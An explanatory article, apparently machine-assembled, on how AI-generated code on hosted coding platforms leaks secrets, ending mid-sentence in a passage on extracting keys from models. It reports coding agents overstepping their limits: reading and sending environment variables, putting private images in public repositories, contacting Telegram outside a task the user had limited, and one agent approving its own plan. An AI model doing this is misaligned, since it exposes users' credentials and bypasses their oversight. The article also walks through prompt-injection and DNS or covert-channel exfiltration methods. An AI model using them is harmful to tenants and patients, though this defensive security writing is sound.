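# Secret leaks through AI-generated code on hosted coding platforms, and how to keep secrets from the model

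## What is a hosted coding platform, and which secrets does it hold?

A hosted coding platform is a service in which a language model writes code and the provider's own machines run or publish it. The code usually needs access to other systems, such as a payment service, a database or a code repository. It gets that access with a secret, which is a value such as an API key, a password or an access token that lets whoever holds it use a service. The code and the secret are then both on machines the user does not control, and the code can read the secret and send it to someone with no right to it, which security engineers call exfiltration. Either an attacker or a mistake can cause this. The main defense in current designs is to let the code use a secret without revealing its value to the model or, in stronger versions, to the code itself.

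### Three kinds of platform

App builders such as Lovable, Replit and Base44 serve people who may not program at all. The user describes an app in a chat, and the platform writes it, hosts it and gives it a web address. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, cite Lovable's figures of more than eight million users and over 100,000 new applications a day in early 2026. They also collected 9,041 open-source applications that Lovable or Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code had written almost entirely. Of the 8,695 web applications among them, 984 (about 11%) were live on the public internet. The collection left out trivial projects, so the share across all Lovable projects is probably lower. Even a few per cent would mean thousands of new public sites a day.

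Cloud coding agents, such as OpenAI's Codex cloud and Cursor's cloud agents, work on existing software. They copy a customer's code repository onto a machine in the provider's cloud, where the model edits and tests the code, and then return a proposed change. According to Cursor's *Security overview*, a run ends when the agent pushes its branch and opens a draft pull request, a proposal that a person reviews before it joins the main code. Codex shows the user the changed lines and lets them decide whether to open a pull request, according to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*.

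Managed agent sandboxes are a service for developers who want to build their own product around an agent. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (September 2026) announced one such service. OpenAI runs the agent, and the developer chooses where its code executes: on OpenAI's machines, on the developer's own, or with a partner such as Cloudflare, Modal or Vercel. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* describes a similar service. The agent's task doesn't have to be building software. In OpenAI's sample request, the agent uses code to find out why a service is returning errors. The categories can also nest, since a company could build an app builder on top of a managed sandbox.

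Each customer of a platform is a tenant. Many tenants share the provider's machines or databases, and the provider has to keep them apart.

### From a prompt to a live app

Suppose a receptionist at a small clinic opens an app builder and asks for a page where patients can book a time and pay a deposit. The finished system will use three secrets: a payment key for collecting deposits, a password for the database of patients and appointments, and a deploy token, which lets its holder publish a new version of the site.

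The receptionist's request goes to the harness, the program that calls the model. The model can only produce text, so to open a file or run a command, it writes a tool call, a structured request that the harness carries out. Commands run in the sandbox, an isolated machine or container. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes this exchange as a single interface that takes a tool's name and some input and returns a string of text.

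The harness adds that string to the model context, which is all the text the model receives at a given step: instructions, the chat, files it has opened, and the output of earlier commands. Then it calls the model again. For the clinic, the model might write the booking page, run it, get an error about a missing database table, create the table, and run the page again. Every file and error message along the way enters the context. This matters for security because anything a tool returns can influence which tool the model picks next, as *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) points out.

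Once the code works, a build step converts it into a form that browsers and servers can run. The build may need secrets, such as a token for downloading private software packages. Publishing then makes the app available on the public internet. Lovable divides an app into a frontend, which runs in each visitor's browser, where the visitor can inspect or change it; backend code, which runs on a server; and a database.

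After that, the model is no longer involved unless the clinic asks for changes. Each booking runs the code the model wrote earlier, and that code may keep using the payment key for years.

### Whose secrets they are, and what each one allows

Most of these secrets are bearer credentials. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the internet standard for bearer tokens, defines them as credentials that anyone who has them can use, without also proving control of a cryptographic key. If someone copies the clinic's payment key, the payment provider cannot tell the thief from the clinic from the key alone. An issuer can still limit the damage by making a credential expire soon or restricting what it can do.

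Platforms commonly give code a secret as an environment variable, a named value that a program receives from its surroundings when it starts. The clinic's code refers to the payment key by a name such as `STRIPE_SECRET_KEY`, so the value never has to appear in the source code. Lovable delivers secrets to backend code this way, and Base44's *Set secret* describes the same arrangement. This protects the value from people who read the source, but not from a program that runs with those variables, which can simply print them. Replit acknowledges that organization members who lack permission to view a secret's value can still get it by printing the environment variables.

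**Keys to the platform itself.** A Lovable project that uses the built-in AI has a `LOVABLE_API_KEY`, which the platform issues and manages. A thief could presumably use it to run AI requests at someone else's expense, and Lovable lets users replace the key if they suspect it has been exposed. Keys that control agents are more dangerous. Anthropic at first kept the harness, session log, sandbox and credentials in a single container. Anthropic writes that anyone who stole those credentials could start new, unrestricted sessions and give them work. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends using two keys. The developer's application key, which can start sessions, stays outside the sandbox. A weaker environment key goes inside, where generated code can read it, but it can only connect an environment.

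**The tenant's service keys and data.** Anyone with the clinic's unrestricted payment key can charge cards, issue refunds and look up past payments. The database password gives access to every patient's record. Some credentials are present even though nobody at the clinic entered them. When a user turns on Lovable's built-in backend, Lovable automatically fills in the database address and a "service role" key. That key bypasses row-level security, the database rules that limit each signed-in user to certain rows. The database also has a public key, which is meant for the browser and which those rules do restrict. People and coding agents constantly confuse the two keys, according to OpenSourceMalware's *Security Anti-Patterns Caused by AI Coding Tools*. The tenant's source code also belongs in this group. It grants no access by itself, but it can be valuable, and careless programmers leave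 keys in it.

**Deploy credentials** let their holder publish code, push to a repository or change running infrastructure. Cursor's *Secrets & Network* asks customers to give its GitHub app read and write access to any repository they want agents to edit. Anyone with the clinic's deploy token can publish a version of the site that reads the payment key and the database password, so in practice the token may give as much access as both of them together.

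**The data of an app's end users**, such as patients' names, phone numbers and appointments, is protected by the database password. It is not a secret in the sense used here, because it doesn't give access to anything. It belongs to people who never chose the platform, and it can leak even when every key stays safe. Deng and colleagues found a live healthcare platform that exposed a large volume of customer information because its access checks were broken, which hiding secrets better would not have prevented.

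### Prompt injection and egress

In a prompt injection, someone plants text in material a model reads, and the model follows it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. This is indirect prompt injection, because the candidate has no access to the recruiter's system and only has to write something it will process.

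The title refers to SQL injection, an older attack in which text from a web form runs as a database command. Developers can reliably prevent that attack because a database engine can keep commands and data apart. A language model, however, predicts what comes next in a single stream of text, and nothing in its design marks part of that stream as only data. David C thinks there may never be a complete fix for this problem, and advises developers to focus on non-AI safeguards that limit what the system can do once an injection succeeds.

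Coding agents read a lot of text written by strangers, such as web pages, package documentation and bug reports. While building the booking page, the clinic's agent might look up a calendar library and find a planted instruction to collect the environment variables and send them somewhere. Cursor's cloud agents run terminal commands without asking for approval each time, and Cursor warns that this creates a risk of data exfiltration through prompt injection. Secrets can also leak without an attacker. Podala Narasimha counts model error with no adversary present as a separate threat, and code that writes the database password to a log file would be an example.

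Egress is network traffic that leaves the sandbox, and egress control means rules about which outside addresses the sandbox may contact, often a list of allowed hosts. Defaults differ even between OpenAI's own products, so a customer has to check the setting for each product. Cursor's cloud agents have internet access unless the customer restricts it. Codex cloud keeps the agent offline unless the customer allows access, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. The sandboxes that OpenAI hosts for its Agents API normally start with outbound access on, but a customer can restrict it to a list of up to 100 exact hosts.

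### Three places a secret can be

A secret can be in the model context, the sandbox or the deployed app, and keeping it out of one does not keep it out of the others. A provider's promise to keep secrets from the model applies only to the model context.

A secret can enter the model's context when a user pastes it into the chat, the agent opens a configuration file that contains it, or a command prints it. Lovable tells users never to paste keys into the chat, and its agent asks for them through a separate secure form.

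A secret can be available in the sandbox without appearing in the model's context, as with Cursor's "Runtime Secrets". Cursor replaces their values with a marker in the chat transcript, command results and commits, so the model does not see them there. It still loads the values into the sandbox as environment variables, because programs need them to work. Code that the model writes can therefore use a value that the model has never read, and could also send it elsewhere. OpenAI similarly warns that a secret stored safely in a secrets manager becomes exposed to generated code as soon as someone injects it into the environment. Codex cloud goes further and removes secrets before the agent starts.

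The deployed app is separate from both the model's context and the sandbox. Lovable leaves a project's secrets out of the build and supplies them to the backend code when the app runs. The model has finished by then, but it wrote the code that receives the payment key. If that code includes the key in an error message to a visitor, the key leaks regardless of how well the context and the sandbox were protected. Keys can also leak through the frontend, because the build in Lovable projects copies any variable whose name begins with `VITE_` into the files that every visitor downloads. This is fine for a public key but would expose the clinic's payment key.

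For the clinic, the three secrets have to be in different places:

| Secret | What a holder can do | Does the sandbox need it? | Does the live app need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment key | Charge cards, issue refunds, read payment records | Only to test payments, and a test key would do | Yes, in the backend |
| Database password | Read and change every patient's record | Only to test against the real database or change its tables | Yes, in the backend |
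| Deploy token | Replace the site's code | Only if the agent publishes the site itself | No |

The table has no column for the model's context because none of the three secrets needs to be there. To write code that charges a deposit, the model needs the variable name `STRIPE_SECRET_KEY` but not its value.

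## How can generated code read a secret and send it out?

A leak requires four things: the secret is stored where the code can read it, something makes the code read it, the value leaves by some route, and someone receives it. Removing any one of these stops the leak. NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which tests systems by attacking them, assessed a range of agents over six months and kept finding the same weaknesses in the ones it could exploit: too little control over who could reach the agent, tools that ran arbitrary code, no control over outbound traffic, and secrets in plain text. A plain-text secret is fairly safe in a sandbox that data can't leave, but most sandboxes have several ways out.

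### Where the secret lies

Secrets are usually stored in environment variables. A program passes a copy of its environment variables to any program it starts, unless the programmer prevents it. The calendar library on the clinic's booking page would run in the same process as the page's server code, so it could read the payment key too.

Removing the variables before starting a program doesn't always help. Linux provides information about each running process in files under `/proc`, and one of those files lists the variables the process started with. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, stripped secrets from the environment of the commands it ran, but a researcher named Meged found that such a command could read them from the files of its parent process, according to Expert Insights' *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*. Google gave the flaw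 the maximum severity score of 10 and redesigned the agent's trust model.

Configuration files are another source of secrets. Many projects keep a `.env` file, a plain list of variables and their values, and malware looks for it first. Developers now also write instruction files for coding agents, and some put keys in them. Radware's *The New .env* reports Stripe payment keys, database passwords and Supabase "service role" keys in such files in public repositories. In two-thirds of the repositories that leaked a key this way, the key appeared in none of the project's other documentation. Developers seem to treat the agent's file as more private than it is. Settings that an agent saves in the repository can also contain secrets. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports that the security firm Apiiro found 1,122 secrets in files where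 Claude Code stores the commands a user has told it not to ask about again.

Some credentials aren't stored in a file or variable. A machine rented from a cloud provider can get information about itself from a metadata service at a fixed internal address, usually 169.254.169.254, and the response may include temporary credentials for the customer's cloud account. Unit 42, a research team at Palo Alto Networks, examined this service on Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a managed service for running agents. *Cracks in the Bedrock* reports that the metadata service did not require a session token, so an attacker who could trick an app into fetching an address of the attacker's choice could obtain the credentials. What the attacker could then do with them depends on the permissions the customer gives the agent. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms* reports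 that the default role in Amazon's starter toolkit could include full access to the account's stored secrets and read access to all its storage buckets.

Pluto Security probed Anthropic's Managed Agents from inside the sandbox, as a customer could. Anthropic had blocked the metadata address, but the agent could still see the environment variables, every mounted file and its own system prompt.

### What makes the code read it

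On a hosted platform, the user may be the attacker. Anyone can sign up, ask for code that searches the machine, and run it, without having to trick the model. The user's sandbox should hold only that user's secrets, so the attacker's targets are the provider's keys and other tenants' data.

In a prompt injection, the user is honest and the attacker supplies only text. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* gives an example in which the attacker writes a bug report, claims that a script causes an error, and asks the reader to run it and report the output. The script sends the project's latest commit, a saved set of changes, to an outside server. Nothing in the report looks like an order to steal anything, and a programmer would normally run the script to investigate the bug.

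A poisoned package can steal secrets once the model installs it, because packages can run their own code during installation. On August 26, 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a build tool with roughly four million downloads a week, according to Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories*. The malware checked whether the machine had an AI coding agent and, if so, prompted it to search the disk for files likely to contain secrets, according to Okta's *The s1ngularity attack*. A later campaign, Shai-Hulud 2, didn't use AI agents. GitGuardian counted 33,185 unique secrets from 6,943 infected machines. Of those machines, 59% were automated build machines rather than laptops.

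The remaining cause is model error. Udinmwen (2026), in *'I leaked secrets'*, reported a case for TechRadar in November. An AI coding assistant doing a routine code review couldn't find its configuration file, so it read all the variables on the PC instead. It leaked live passwords, including production ones, and human-resources tokens. The assistant had also read entire configuration files repeatedly over ten sessions. A cloud agent with secrets in its environment variables could make the same mistake.

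Glow, an endpoint security company, found a larger set of accidents with a similar cause. Developers had asked agents to attach screenshots to pull requests in private repositories, but GitHub offered no way to do that from the command line. Many agents created a public repository and put the images there instead. Glow's *PixelLeak* (September 2026) counts more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organizations, mostly showing unreleased products and customer records rather than keys. Glow reproduced the behavior with Claude Code running Opus 5. The agent correctly reasoned that GitHub couldn't display images from a private repository to reviewers, but it concluded that a public repository was the only way to meet the request, without considering who else could see the images.

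Telling the agent to be careful is weak protection against this kind of error. In *Security post-mortem & suggestion*, a physician building a medical app with Google's coding tool Antigravity reports telling the agent to flag unsafe practices, an instruction the agent confirmed in writing. The agent then put a Gemini API key into the files that every visitor's browser downloads, without warning the physician. Someone collected the key and ran up about $6,700 in charges. *Antigravity agent exposed local secrets and performed unrequested external API calls* describes a task that another user had limited to one test target. The agent read the `.env` file anyway, printed the tokens for several Telegram bots and used them to contact Telegram. Each account comes from a single user. Neither case involved planted text, so a filter that looks for prompt injections would not have caught it.

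### Routes out, and who receives the secret

The most obvious way for generated code to send out a secret is a web request to a server the attacker runs. Security researcher Johann Rehberger tried this and several other methods in April 2025 on Devin, a cloud coding agent from the company Cognition. He published the results that August, and *How Devin AI Can Leak Your Secrets via Multiple Means*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, covers the main tests. Devin had unrestricted internet access by default and received users' secrets as environment variables. Rehberger planted instructions in a GitHub issue (a bug report or request on the code-hosting site) and asked Devin to investigate the latest issue. Devin's first attempts to send the variables failed with errors, and it corrected the command until it worked.

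Devin can also operate a web browser. Visiting a web address can send data, because the address can contain the data. Devin wrote a short program to encode the variables for use in an address. In another test, it pasted Jira and Slack tokens into an outside website.

**Rendered images and links.** Chat windows often display images from whatever address the model writes. If the address contains a secret, displaying the image sends the secret to the image's server. The request normally comes from the user's browser, so egress control on the sandbox doesn't cover it. Leaking a secret through an image worked on Devin. Slack link previews can leak secrets in a similar way, because Slack can fetch a preview of any link in a message. Cognition had turned previews off for Devin's messages, so nothing leaked automatically. Rehberger could still hide a secret in a link as invisible characters, and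 clicking the link sent the secret.

**Preview pages.** Devin has a tool that gives a program on its machine a public web address, so that users can try out a new site. In Embrace The Red's *AI Kill Chain in Action*, Rehberger got Devin to start a web server that listed the machine's files, publish it with this tool, and leak the address through an image. Devin refused at first, but complied once he split the instructions between two web pages so that each looked less suspicious. In another test, described in Embrace The Red's *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection*, Devin ran the attacker's program and quickly cancelled it, but the program could already have sent the secrets, which takes a few milliseconds. Both results count against relying on the model's own refusals.

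A human approval step has similar gaps. Jules, Google's cloud coding agent, proposes a plan and waits for the user to approve it. In May 2025, Rehberger found that Jules could read a file and send it out before proposing a plan, through either an image or its tool for viewing websites. Embrace The Red's *Google Jules* still calls the plan step good design, and suggests that the plan list every address Jules intends to contact. Embrace The Red's *Jules Zombie Agent* also reports that Jules approved its own plan if the user didn't respond within a set time, which was two minutes when Rehberger last checked, and that it didn't ask for approval again when tasks were added later in the same session.

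Cloud coding agents normally deliver their work through **commits and pull requests**, so a platform can't block these without also blocking that work. Knostic, a security company, reports that Claude Code put a Gemini key belonging to Knostic's chief executive into a test file and uploaded the file to a branch of the project. If a repository is public, anyone can read what the agent commits to it.

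**Name lookups** can get data out of a sandbox that cannot open a web connection. Before a program contacts a site, it looks up the site's numeric address in the Domain Name System (DNS). Servers forward the query until it reaches one that the domain's owner controls. If an attacker owns the domain, the code can look up a name under it that starts with a secret, and the attacker's server logs the full name. Willison notes in *The Summer of Johann* that Rehberger leaked data through DNS using a few network-testing commands that Claude Code used to run without asking the user.

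The same route turned up in a hosted product, Amazon's AgentCore. Amazon had advertised its "Sandbox" network mode as complete isolation, but BeyondTrust (2026) found that it still allowed DNS queries and used them to control a machine inside the sandbox interactively. By contrast, when Pluto Security tried direct DNS lookups and raw connections from Anthropic's sandbox, every attempt failed, although the default setting allowed ordinary web access to any site.

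**An attacker's account on an allowed service** is the hardest route to close with a list of approved hosts. OpenAI's Codex cloud offers a preset list of 71 domains that developers commonly need. When the list appeared in June 2025, the programmer Simon Willison warned that any of them might provide a way to send data out (Willison, in *Codex agent internet access*). Rehberger noticed that the list included azure.com, and anyone who rents a machine from Microsoft can get an address ending in that name. He rented one, and an injected instruction made Codex connect to it (Embrace The Red, *Turning ChatGPT Codex Into A ZombAI Agent*).

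The attacker doesn't need to rent a machine to receive stolen files. An injected instruction can include the attacker's own API key for an approved service and tell the agent to upload files with it. PromptArmor's *Configuring Codex Securely Across Every Platform and Use Case* (2026) describes this attack on Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that could reach Anthropic's own API. The files went to Anthropic's servers, into the attacker's account. OpenAI suggests limiting agents to request types that normally only fetch data, and Willison thought that wise. This helps, but in January 2026 Willison covered a leak from the email assistant Superhuman in which a fetch request to a Google Form was enough, because Google Forms saves data sent that way.

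The receiver may be the attacker's server, an account at a legitimate company, or the public. When a secret leaks by accident, there may be no receiver at first; for example, the physician's key did no damage until someone found it.

The vendors' responses to the tests on hosted agents varied a lot:

| Target | Route | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Devin, April 2025 | Web request, browser, image, preview page | Cognition acknowledged the reports, then left questions about a fix unanswered for over 120 days |
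| Jules, May 2025 | Image, website-viewing tool, malware download | Google closed the malware report as something it was already tracking; Embrace The Red found the leaks only partly fixed in August |
| Codex cloud, June 2025 | Attacker's machine under azure.com | OpenAI closed the report the same day as "Not Applicable" |
| AgentCore, 2026 | DNS | Amazon closed the route, according to BeyondTrust's update of April 22 |

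The azure.com route still worked in May 2026, according to PromptArmor, and OpenAI still had the domain on its preset list in September. Users can avoid it by keeping Codex offline or writing their own list. *Devin Agent Security Risks*, an assessment by the security vendor Adversa AI that was available in August 2026, still lists Devin's environment variables as accessible to any injected instruction, though it draws on earlier public tests. Amazon's fix may also be incomplete. Gebala reports in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore* that VPC mode, a different network setting, continued to leak DNS queries after Unit 42 published its findings on April 7.

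### The confinement problem

Each of these routes has its own fix, and a platform could try to close them one by one. Whether it could close them all is an old question. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how to run a program so that it cannot pass information to anyone except its caller. He also observed that when an untrustworthy service leaks a customer's confidential data, there is generally no sign of it. The theft of a key may likewise go unnoticed, because a copied key still works for its owner.

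Some of the leaks on Lampson's list are obvious, such as a temporary file that another program can read. Others use parts of a computer that weren't designed for communication. For example, if a system stops programs from writing to a file that another program has open, one program can send a bit by opening the file or leaving it closed, and a second can read the bit by trying to write to the file (Lampson). A program can also signal by varying how heavily it uses the processor. Shmatikov's *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security* sorts channels into legitimate channels, which are a program's declared outputs; storage channels, such as files and network connections; and covert channels, which use mechanisms meant for something else. An agent's pull request is a legitimate channel, while a DNS query containing a key is close to a covert one.

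Even a slow covert channel can send out a secret, because secrets are very small. A key of 40 characters, each chosen at random from 62 symbols (26 capital letters, 26 small letters and ten digits), carries 40 × log₂ 62, or about 238 bits, which is less than 30 bytes.

Such a key fits in a single name lookup. Each part of a domain name, between the dots, can have up to 63 characters. Domain names are not case-sensitive, so the code would first have to rewrite the key with 36 symbols instead of 62, which makes it 47 characters long.

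If the code can send only one bit at a time, it needs 239 requests. It could fetch one harmless public file to signal a 0 and another to signal a 1, provided the attacker can find out which file it fetched. Meged used a similar method against Claude Code's GitHub Action, which runs the agent on GitHub's machines. Expert Insights reports that after Anthropic removed the agent's command-line access, he got secrets out through the public download counters on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anyone can read these counters, so the code can send information by downloading files, without uploading anything.

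A limit on traffic volume doesn't protect a key this small. A cap of one megabyte a day would leave room for more than 33,000 such keys. At one bit a minute, sending out a single key takes just under four hours, and the clinic's booking page may run for years. To work, a cap would have to keep the total leakage over the key's lifetime well below 238 bits, and even a minimal web request is larger than that.

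A cap is more useful against bulk theft. If the clinic has 10,000 patient records of 500 bytes each, a thief limited to one bit per request would need 40 million requests to copy all five megabytes. But the database password is as short as any other key, so if the database accepts outside connections, the thief can take the password first and then download the records from another computer.

According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in a 1975 reply to Lampson that a system can close legitimate and storage channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels carries an unreasonable performance penalty. To stop a program from signaling through timing, for instance, the system would have to give each program its own artificial clock. Unlike Lampson's confined program, code on a hosted platform also has to connect to package hosts and payment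 services to be useful, so full confinement would defeat its purpose. It's more practical to keep the secret's value away from the code.

### One leak at the clinic

Suppose the receptionist has put the live payment key in a sandbox environment variable to test a real deposit. A colleague has limited the sandbox's web access to the payment provider and a package host. The receptionist now asks for a calendar that lets staff drag appointments to new times, and the agent opens the documentation of a calendar library.

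A stranger has added a paragraph to that page, telling coding agents to run a short compatibility check before installing the library. The agent runs the check, which reads the environment variables and tries to send them to the stranger's server, but the colleague's rule blocks the request. The check then encodes the payment key and looks it up as a subdomain of the stranger's domain. The sandbox forwards the lookup, as it does any other, and the stranger's name server logs it. The check then prints a message that the library is compatible, the agent installs the library, and the calendar works.

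The key never appeared in the model's context, because the check didn't print it. The calendar works, so the receptionist has no reason to look further. The stranger can now use the key from any computer, and the clinic may not find out until a patient asks about a strange charge.

If the sandbox had held only a test key, the leak would have been nearly harmless. Blocking outside name lookups would have stopped this version of the attack, but the stranger could have written the check to save the key in a record under their own account with the clinic's payment provider, which the colleague's rule allows the sandbox to contact.

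## Where does a secret end up once the model has seen it?

If the receptionist pastes the clinic's live payment key into the chat instead of the platform's separate form for secrets, and asks the agent to make deposits work, the key enters the model's context. Even without an attacker, ordinary features of the platform can then copy it into the stored chat, the commands the agent runs, the session log, a file of approved commands, a training set, the app's source code and the files that every visitor to the booking page downloads. Deleting the chat message removes only one of these copies.

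### The chat and the commands

The first copies go to the company that runs the model. The model keeps no state between calls, so the harness sends it the whole conversation each time. If the agent makes 40 tool calls while building the deposit page, the harness sends 41 requests, each containing the payment key unless the harness has shortened the conversation. The platform also stores the chat so the receptionist can return to it. A flaw in the platform's access checks can expose stored chats to other users, as happened at Lovable.

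The model also writes the key out again. To check that the key works, the agent might send the payment provider a test request with the key written in the command. Other programs on the same machine can often read the command while it runs, and the harness usually logs it.

### Output that returns to the model

A secret can enter the context even if nobody pastes it in. The best measurements of this come from skills, which are folders of instructions, and often scripts, that equip an agent for a particular task. The harness puts the instructions in the model's context, and the agent can run the scripts. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a random sample of 17,022 skills from a snapshot of the 170,226 on a marketplace called SkillsMP.

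Keyword searches and code analysis narrowed the sample to 3,156 skills that might handle credentials unsafely. The researchers ran each one with Claude Code in a separate container. They supplied fake keys with a unique marker so they could recognize a key in network traffic, files or printed output. Each skill ran three times on an ordinary task and three times on a task containing planted text designed to extract the key. A skill advanced to manual review if it exposed a key in at least two ordinary runs or at least one run with planted text. Three of the researchers reviewed the 1,427 remaining skills, comparing each skill's behavior with its description.

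Of the skills sampled, 520 (3.1%) had confirmed leaks. Eighty-three were malicious, and the other 437 leaked through programmers' carelessness. Those 437 skills had 1,371 flaws, and 1,007 of those flaws (73.5%) exposed a credential through output, mainly print statements that a programmer had added for debugging and never removed. The share falls to 59% when the malicious skills' flaws are included.

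When an agent runs a program, whatever the program prints goes into the model's context, so printing a secret is riskier than when only the programmer sees the screen. One skill for Google's office software printed an access token along with a refresh token, which its holder can use to get new access tokens. Anyone who could then get text to the model, by typing in the chat or planting it on a web page, could ask for both tokens. The clinic's key would also enter the model's context if the booking code printed all its settings at startup.

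These figures count exposures, not thefts. Chen and colleagues treat a credential as leaked once it reaches any channel that the skill neither declares nor needs, even if no outsider reads it. They also report that 89.6% of the affected skills leak during normal execution, but that is hard to reconcile with their test runs. In 237 of the 520 skills, a key appeared in at most one of the three ordinary runs, and they counted the skill as leaking only because planted text drew the key out. The sample comes from a single marketplace, and many skills run on a programmer's own computer. But cloud agents also return printed output to the model, so debug output is a risk on hosted platforms too.

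Coding agents read a project's instruction file at the start of every session, as Radware points out, so a key in that file goes to the model even when the task doesn't involve the key.

### Approved commands

Claude Code asks before running a command it has no permission for, and the user can answer "Yes, and don't ask again". According to Anthropic's documentation, the first such approval creates a file called `.claude/settings.local.json` in the project's folder. Lakera's *Your AI coding assistant just shipped your API keys* explains that this file stores the exact text of the approved command, including any password in it.

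*Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes how a password can end up on GitHub. A developer asks Claude Code to look something up in a test database. Claude Code proposes a command that includes the password from the project's configuration, and the developer approves it permanently. The approved command is saved in the project folder with the password in it, and the developer's next commit may take it to GitHub.

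In November 2026 Apiiro published the results of a search for such files on public GitHub. Press reports gave different totals because they were counting different things. The breakdown in IT Post's *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存。Claude Codeの設定ファイルから秘密情報2,539件、Apiiroが公表* (2026), together with the one in InfoQ's report, reconciles them:

| Number | What Apiiro counted |
|---|---|
| 104,185 | Public copies of the settings file |
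| 1,122 | Copies that contained at least one secret |
| 1,379 | Secrets in those copies |
| 1,160 | Further secrets in older versions of projects, shared settings files and saved agent chats |
| 2,539 | All secrets (1,379 + 1,160) |
| 1,994 | Repositories that contained them |

InfoQ's figure of 1,122 secrets, quoted in the previous section, is therefore a count of files. The headline of The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) uses the number correctly.

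About one in 93 copies of the file that stores approved commands contained a secret, but the risk grows as approvals accumulate. Cornelißen found secrets in one in ten files larger than 8 kilobytes and in fewer than one in 500 files under 500 bytes. Apiiro saw the same behavior with newer models, including Opus 5.5. A better model doesn't solve the problem, because the harness saves the command. Of the 16 coding agents Apiiro examined, only Claude Code stored the full command in the project folder by default.

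The same file had already appeared in npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. *Claude Code can leak secrets in public npm packages* (Williams, 2026) reported in April that publishing a project there can include the file unless the developer excludes it. Lakera monitored about 46,500 packages and found the file in 428, according to bdtechtalks's *The silent threat of Claude Code (and other AI coding assistants)*. Of those files, 33 contained credentials, or one in 13. This rate is about seven times Apiiro's, but it is based on only 33 cases and a different group of developers.

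Apiiro did not try the credentials, so nobody knows how many still worked. GitGuardian did check validity in a separate search of configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to outside tools. Of 24,008 unique secrets in those files, it verified 2,117 as valid, or about 9%. Apiiro's total is also small next to the 28.65 million new secrets that GitGuardian counted in public GitHub commits in 2025, according to Endor Labs' *Secrets in AI generated code*. In the Claude Code case, unlike the others, the developers thought they were answering a question about permissions and had little reason to think they were storing a password.

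IT Post reports that the head of Claude Code at Anthropic has since said the company is considering a feature to remove secrets from saved approvals. Without such a feature, a cloud agent on a hosted platform that copies a repository containing the approvals file also receives any password saved in it, even if the customer never gave the platform any secrets directly.

### Stored sessions and the Cursor incident

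Platforms keep records of agent sessions, often called traces, to investigate faults and train models. A trace can include the user's requests, the model's replies, the commands it runs and their output, so a key that passes through the context can remain in storage long after the session ends. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on November 13, 2026, describes how an attacker used keys from such records to get into the company's internal systems that autumn.

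Cursor shared data with Fireworks, a company that trained and ran models for it, by giving Fireworks an access key to an online storage bucket. Fireworks exposed the key, and an attacker used it to copy data from the bucket. The bucket contained agent traces, mostly from 2025, from users who had not turned on Privacy Mode, so Cursor was allowed to train on their sessions. A small number of the traces still contained credentials.

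Some of those credentials gave the attacker access to Cursor's internal online tools. Cursor doesn't explain whose credentials they were, but some presumably came from its own employees' sessions. The attacker used the tools to reach archived source code, customer-support emails, contact details, summaries of some agent conversations, and copies of credentials that users had sent to the support team.

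On October 29 the attacker used another stolen credential, this one from the internal data, to tamper with Cursor's marketplace for extensions, which are add-ons for the code editor. The attacker put a malicious version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in place of the copies in the cache, the temporary store that the marketplace served downloads from. Cursor estimates that at most 5,000 users may have received the malicious version, which was available for about 11 hours. Anthropic hadn't published it, and Cursor found no malware in Open VSX, the marketplace's original source.

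The tampered extension tried to install a back door that would let the attacker log in to the user's computer remotely. Rojas (2026), in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*, reports that errors in the malware and a lack of administrator rights limited the installation on most Windows and Mac computers. Where the installation succeeded, uninstalling the extension did not remove the back door.

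According to Cursor, fewer than 0.01% of customers had API credentials exposed in the traces, and fewer than 0.05% of the users without Privacy Mode had any traces exposed. Cursor doesn't give a customer total in its post, so the number of people affected can't be worked out from these percentages. The company saw the attacker's last activity on November 1 and blocked it. It reports no effect on its production systems, customers' code repositories or the cloud agents it runs for customer teams.

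Even so few credentials were enough for the attacker to get from a supplier's storage key to an extension that thousands of users could download. Fireworks' key gave read-only access to the bucket, so the attacker couldn't change the traces but could still steal the secrets in them. If the credentials that gave access to Cursor's tools dated from 2025, like most of the traces, they still worked when the attacker tried them in 2026. Credentials with shorter lifetimes might have stopped the attack early on.

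The traces had already left the sandbox by an approved route, so egress control there wouldn't have helped. The attack didn't need prompt injection or a sandbox escape. Cursor has since cut off Fireworks' access, replaced all credentials used across its internal systems, and tightened network restrictions so that, where possible, a stolen credential won't work from an unexpected location.

### Training data and memorized keys

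If a platform trains a model on its traces, a key in them could end up in the model. A model is especially likely to reproduce text word for word if that text appears many times in the training data. A key is a random string, so the model can't work it out from general rules, but it can memorize the key along with the surrounding code, such as the name of the service and the line that assigns the key to a variable.

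In *Practical Secrets Extraction Against Black-Box LLMs*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an outsider could extract such keys from a model using only its written answers. They take the standard code for calling a service, which is usually public, and cut it off where the key would go. They make several versions by changing comments, spacing or variable names, and ask the target model to complete each one. They keep the answers that have the right prefix, length and characters for a real key, and use them to train a second model on their own computer. They can then sample that model as often as they like without paying for more queries or alerting the target's owner.

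Most of the keys a model produces this way are inventions, and invented keys tend to be repetitive. The researchers therefore slide a window of eight characters along each candidate and calculate its entropy, a measure of variety:

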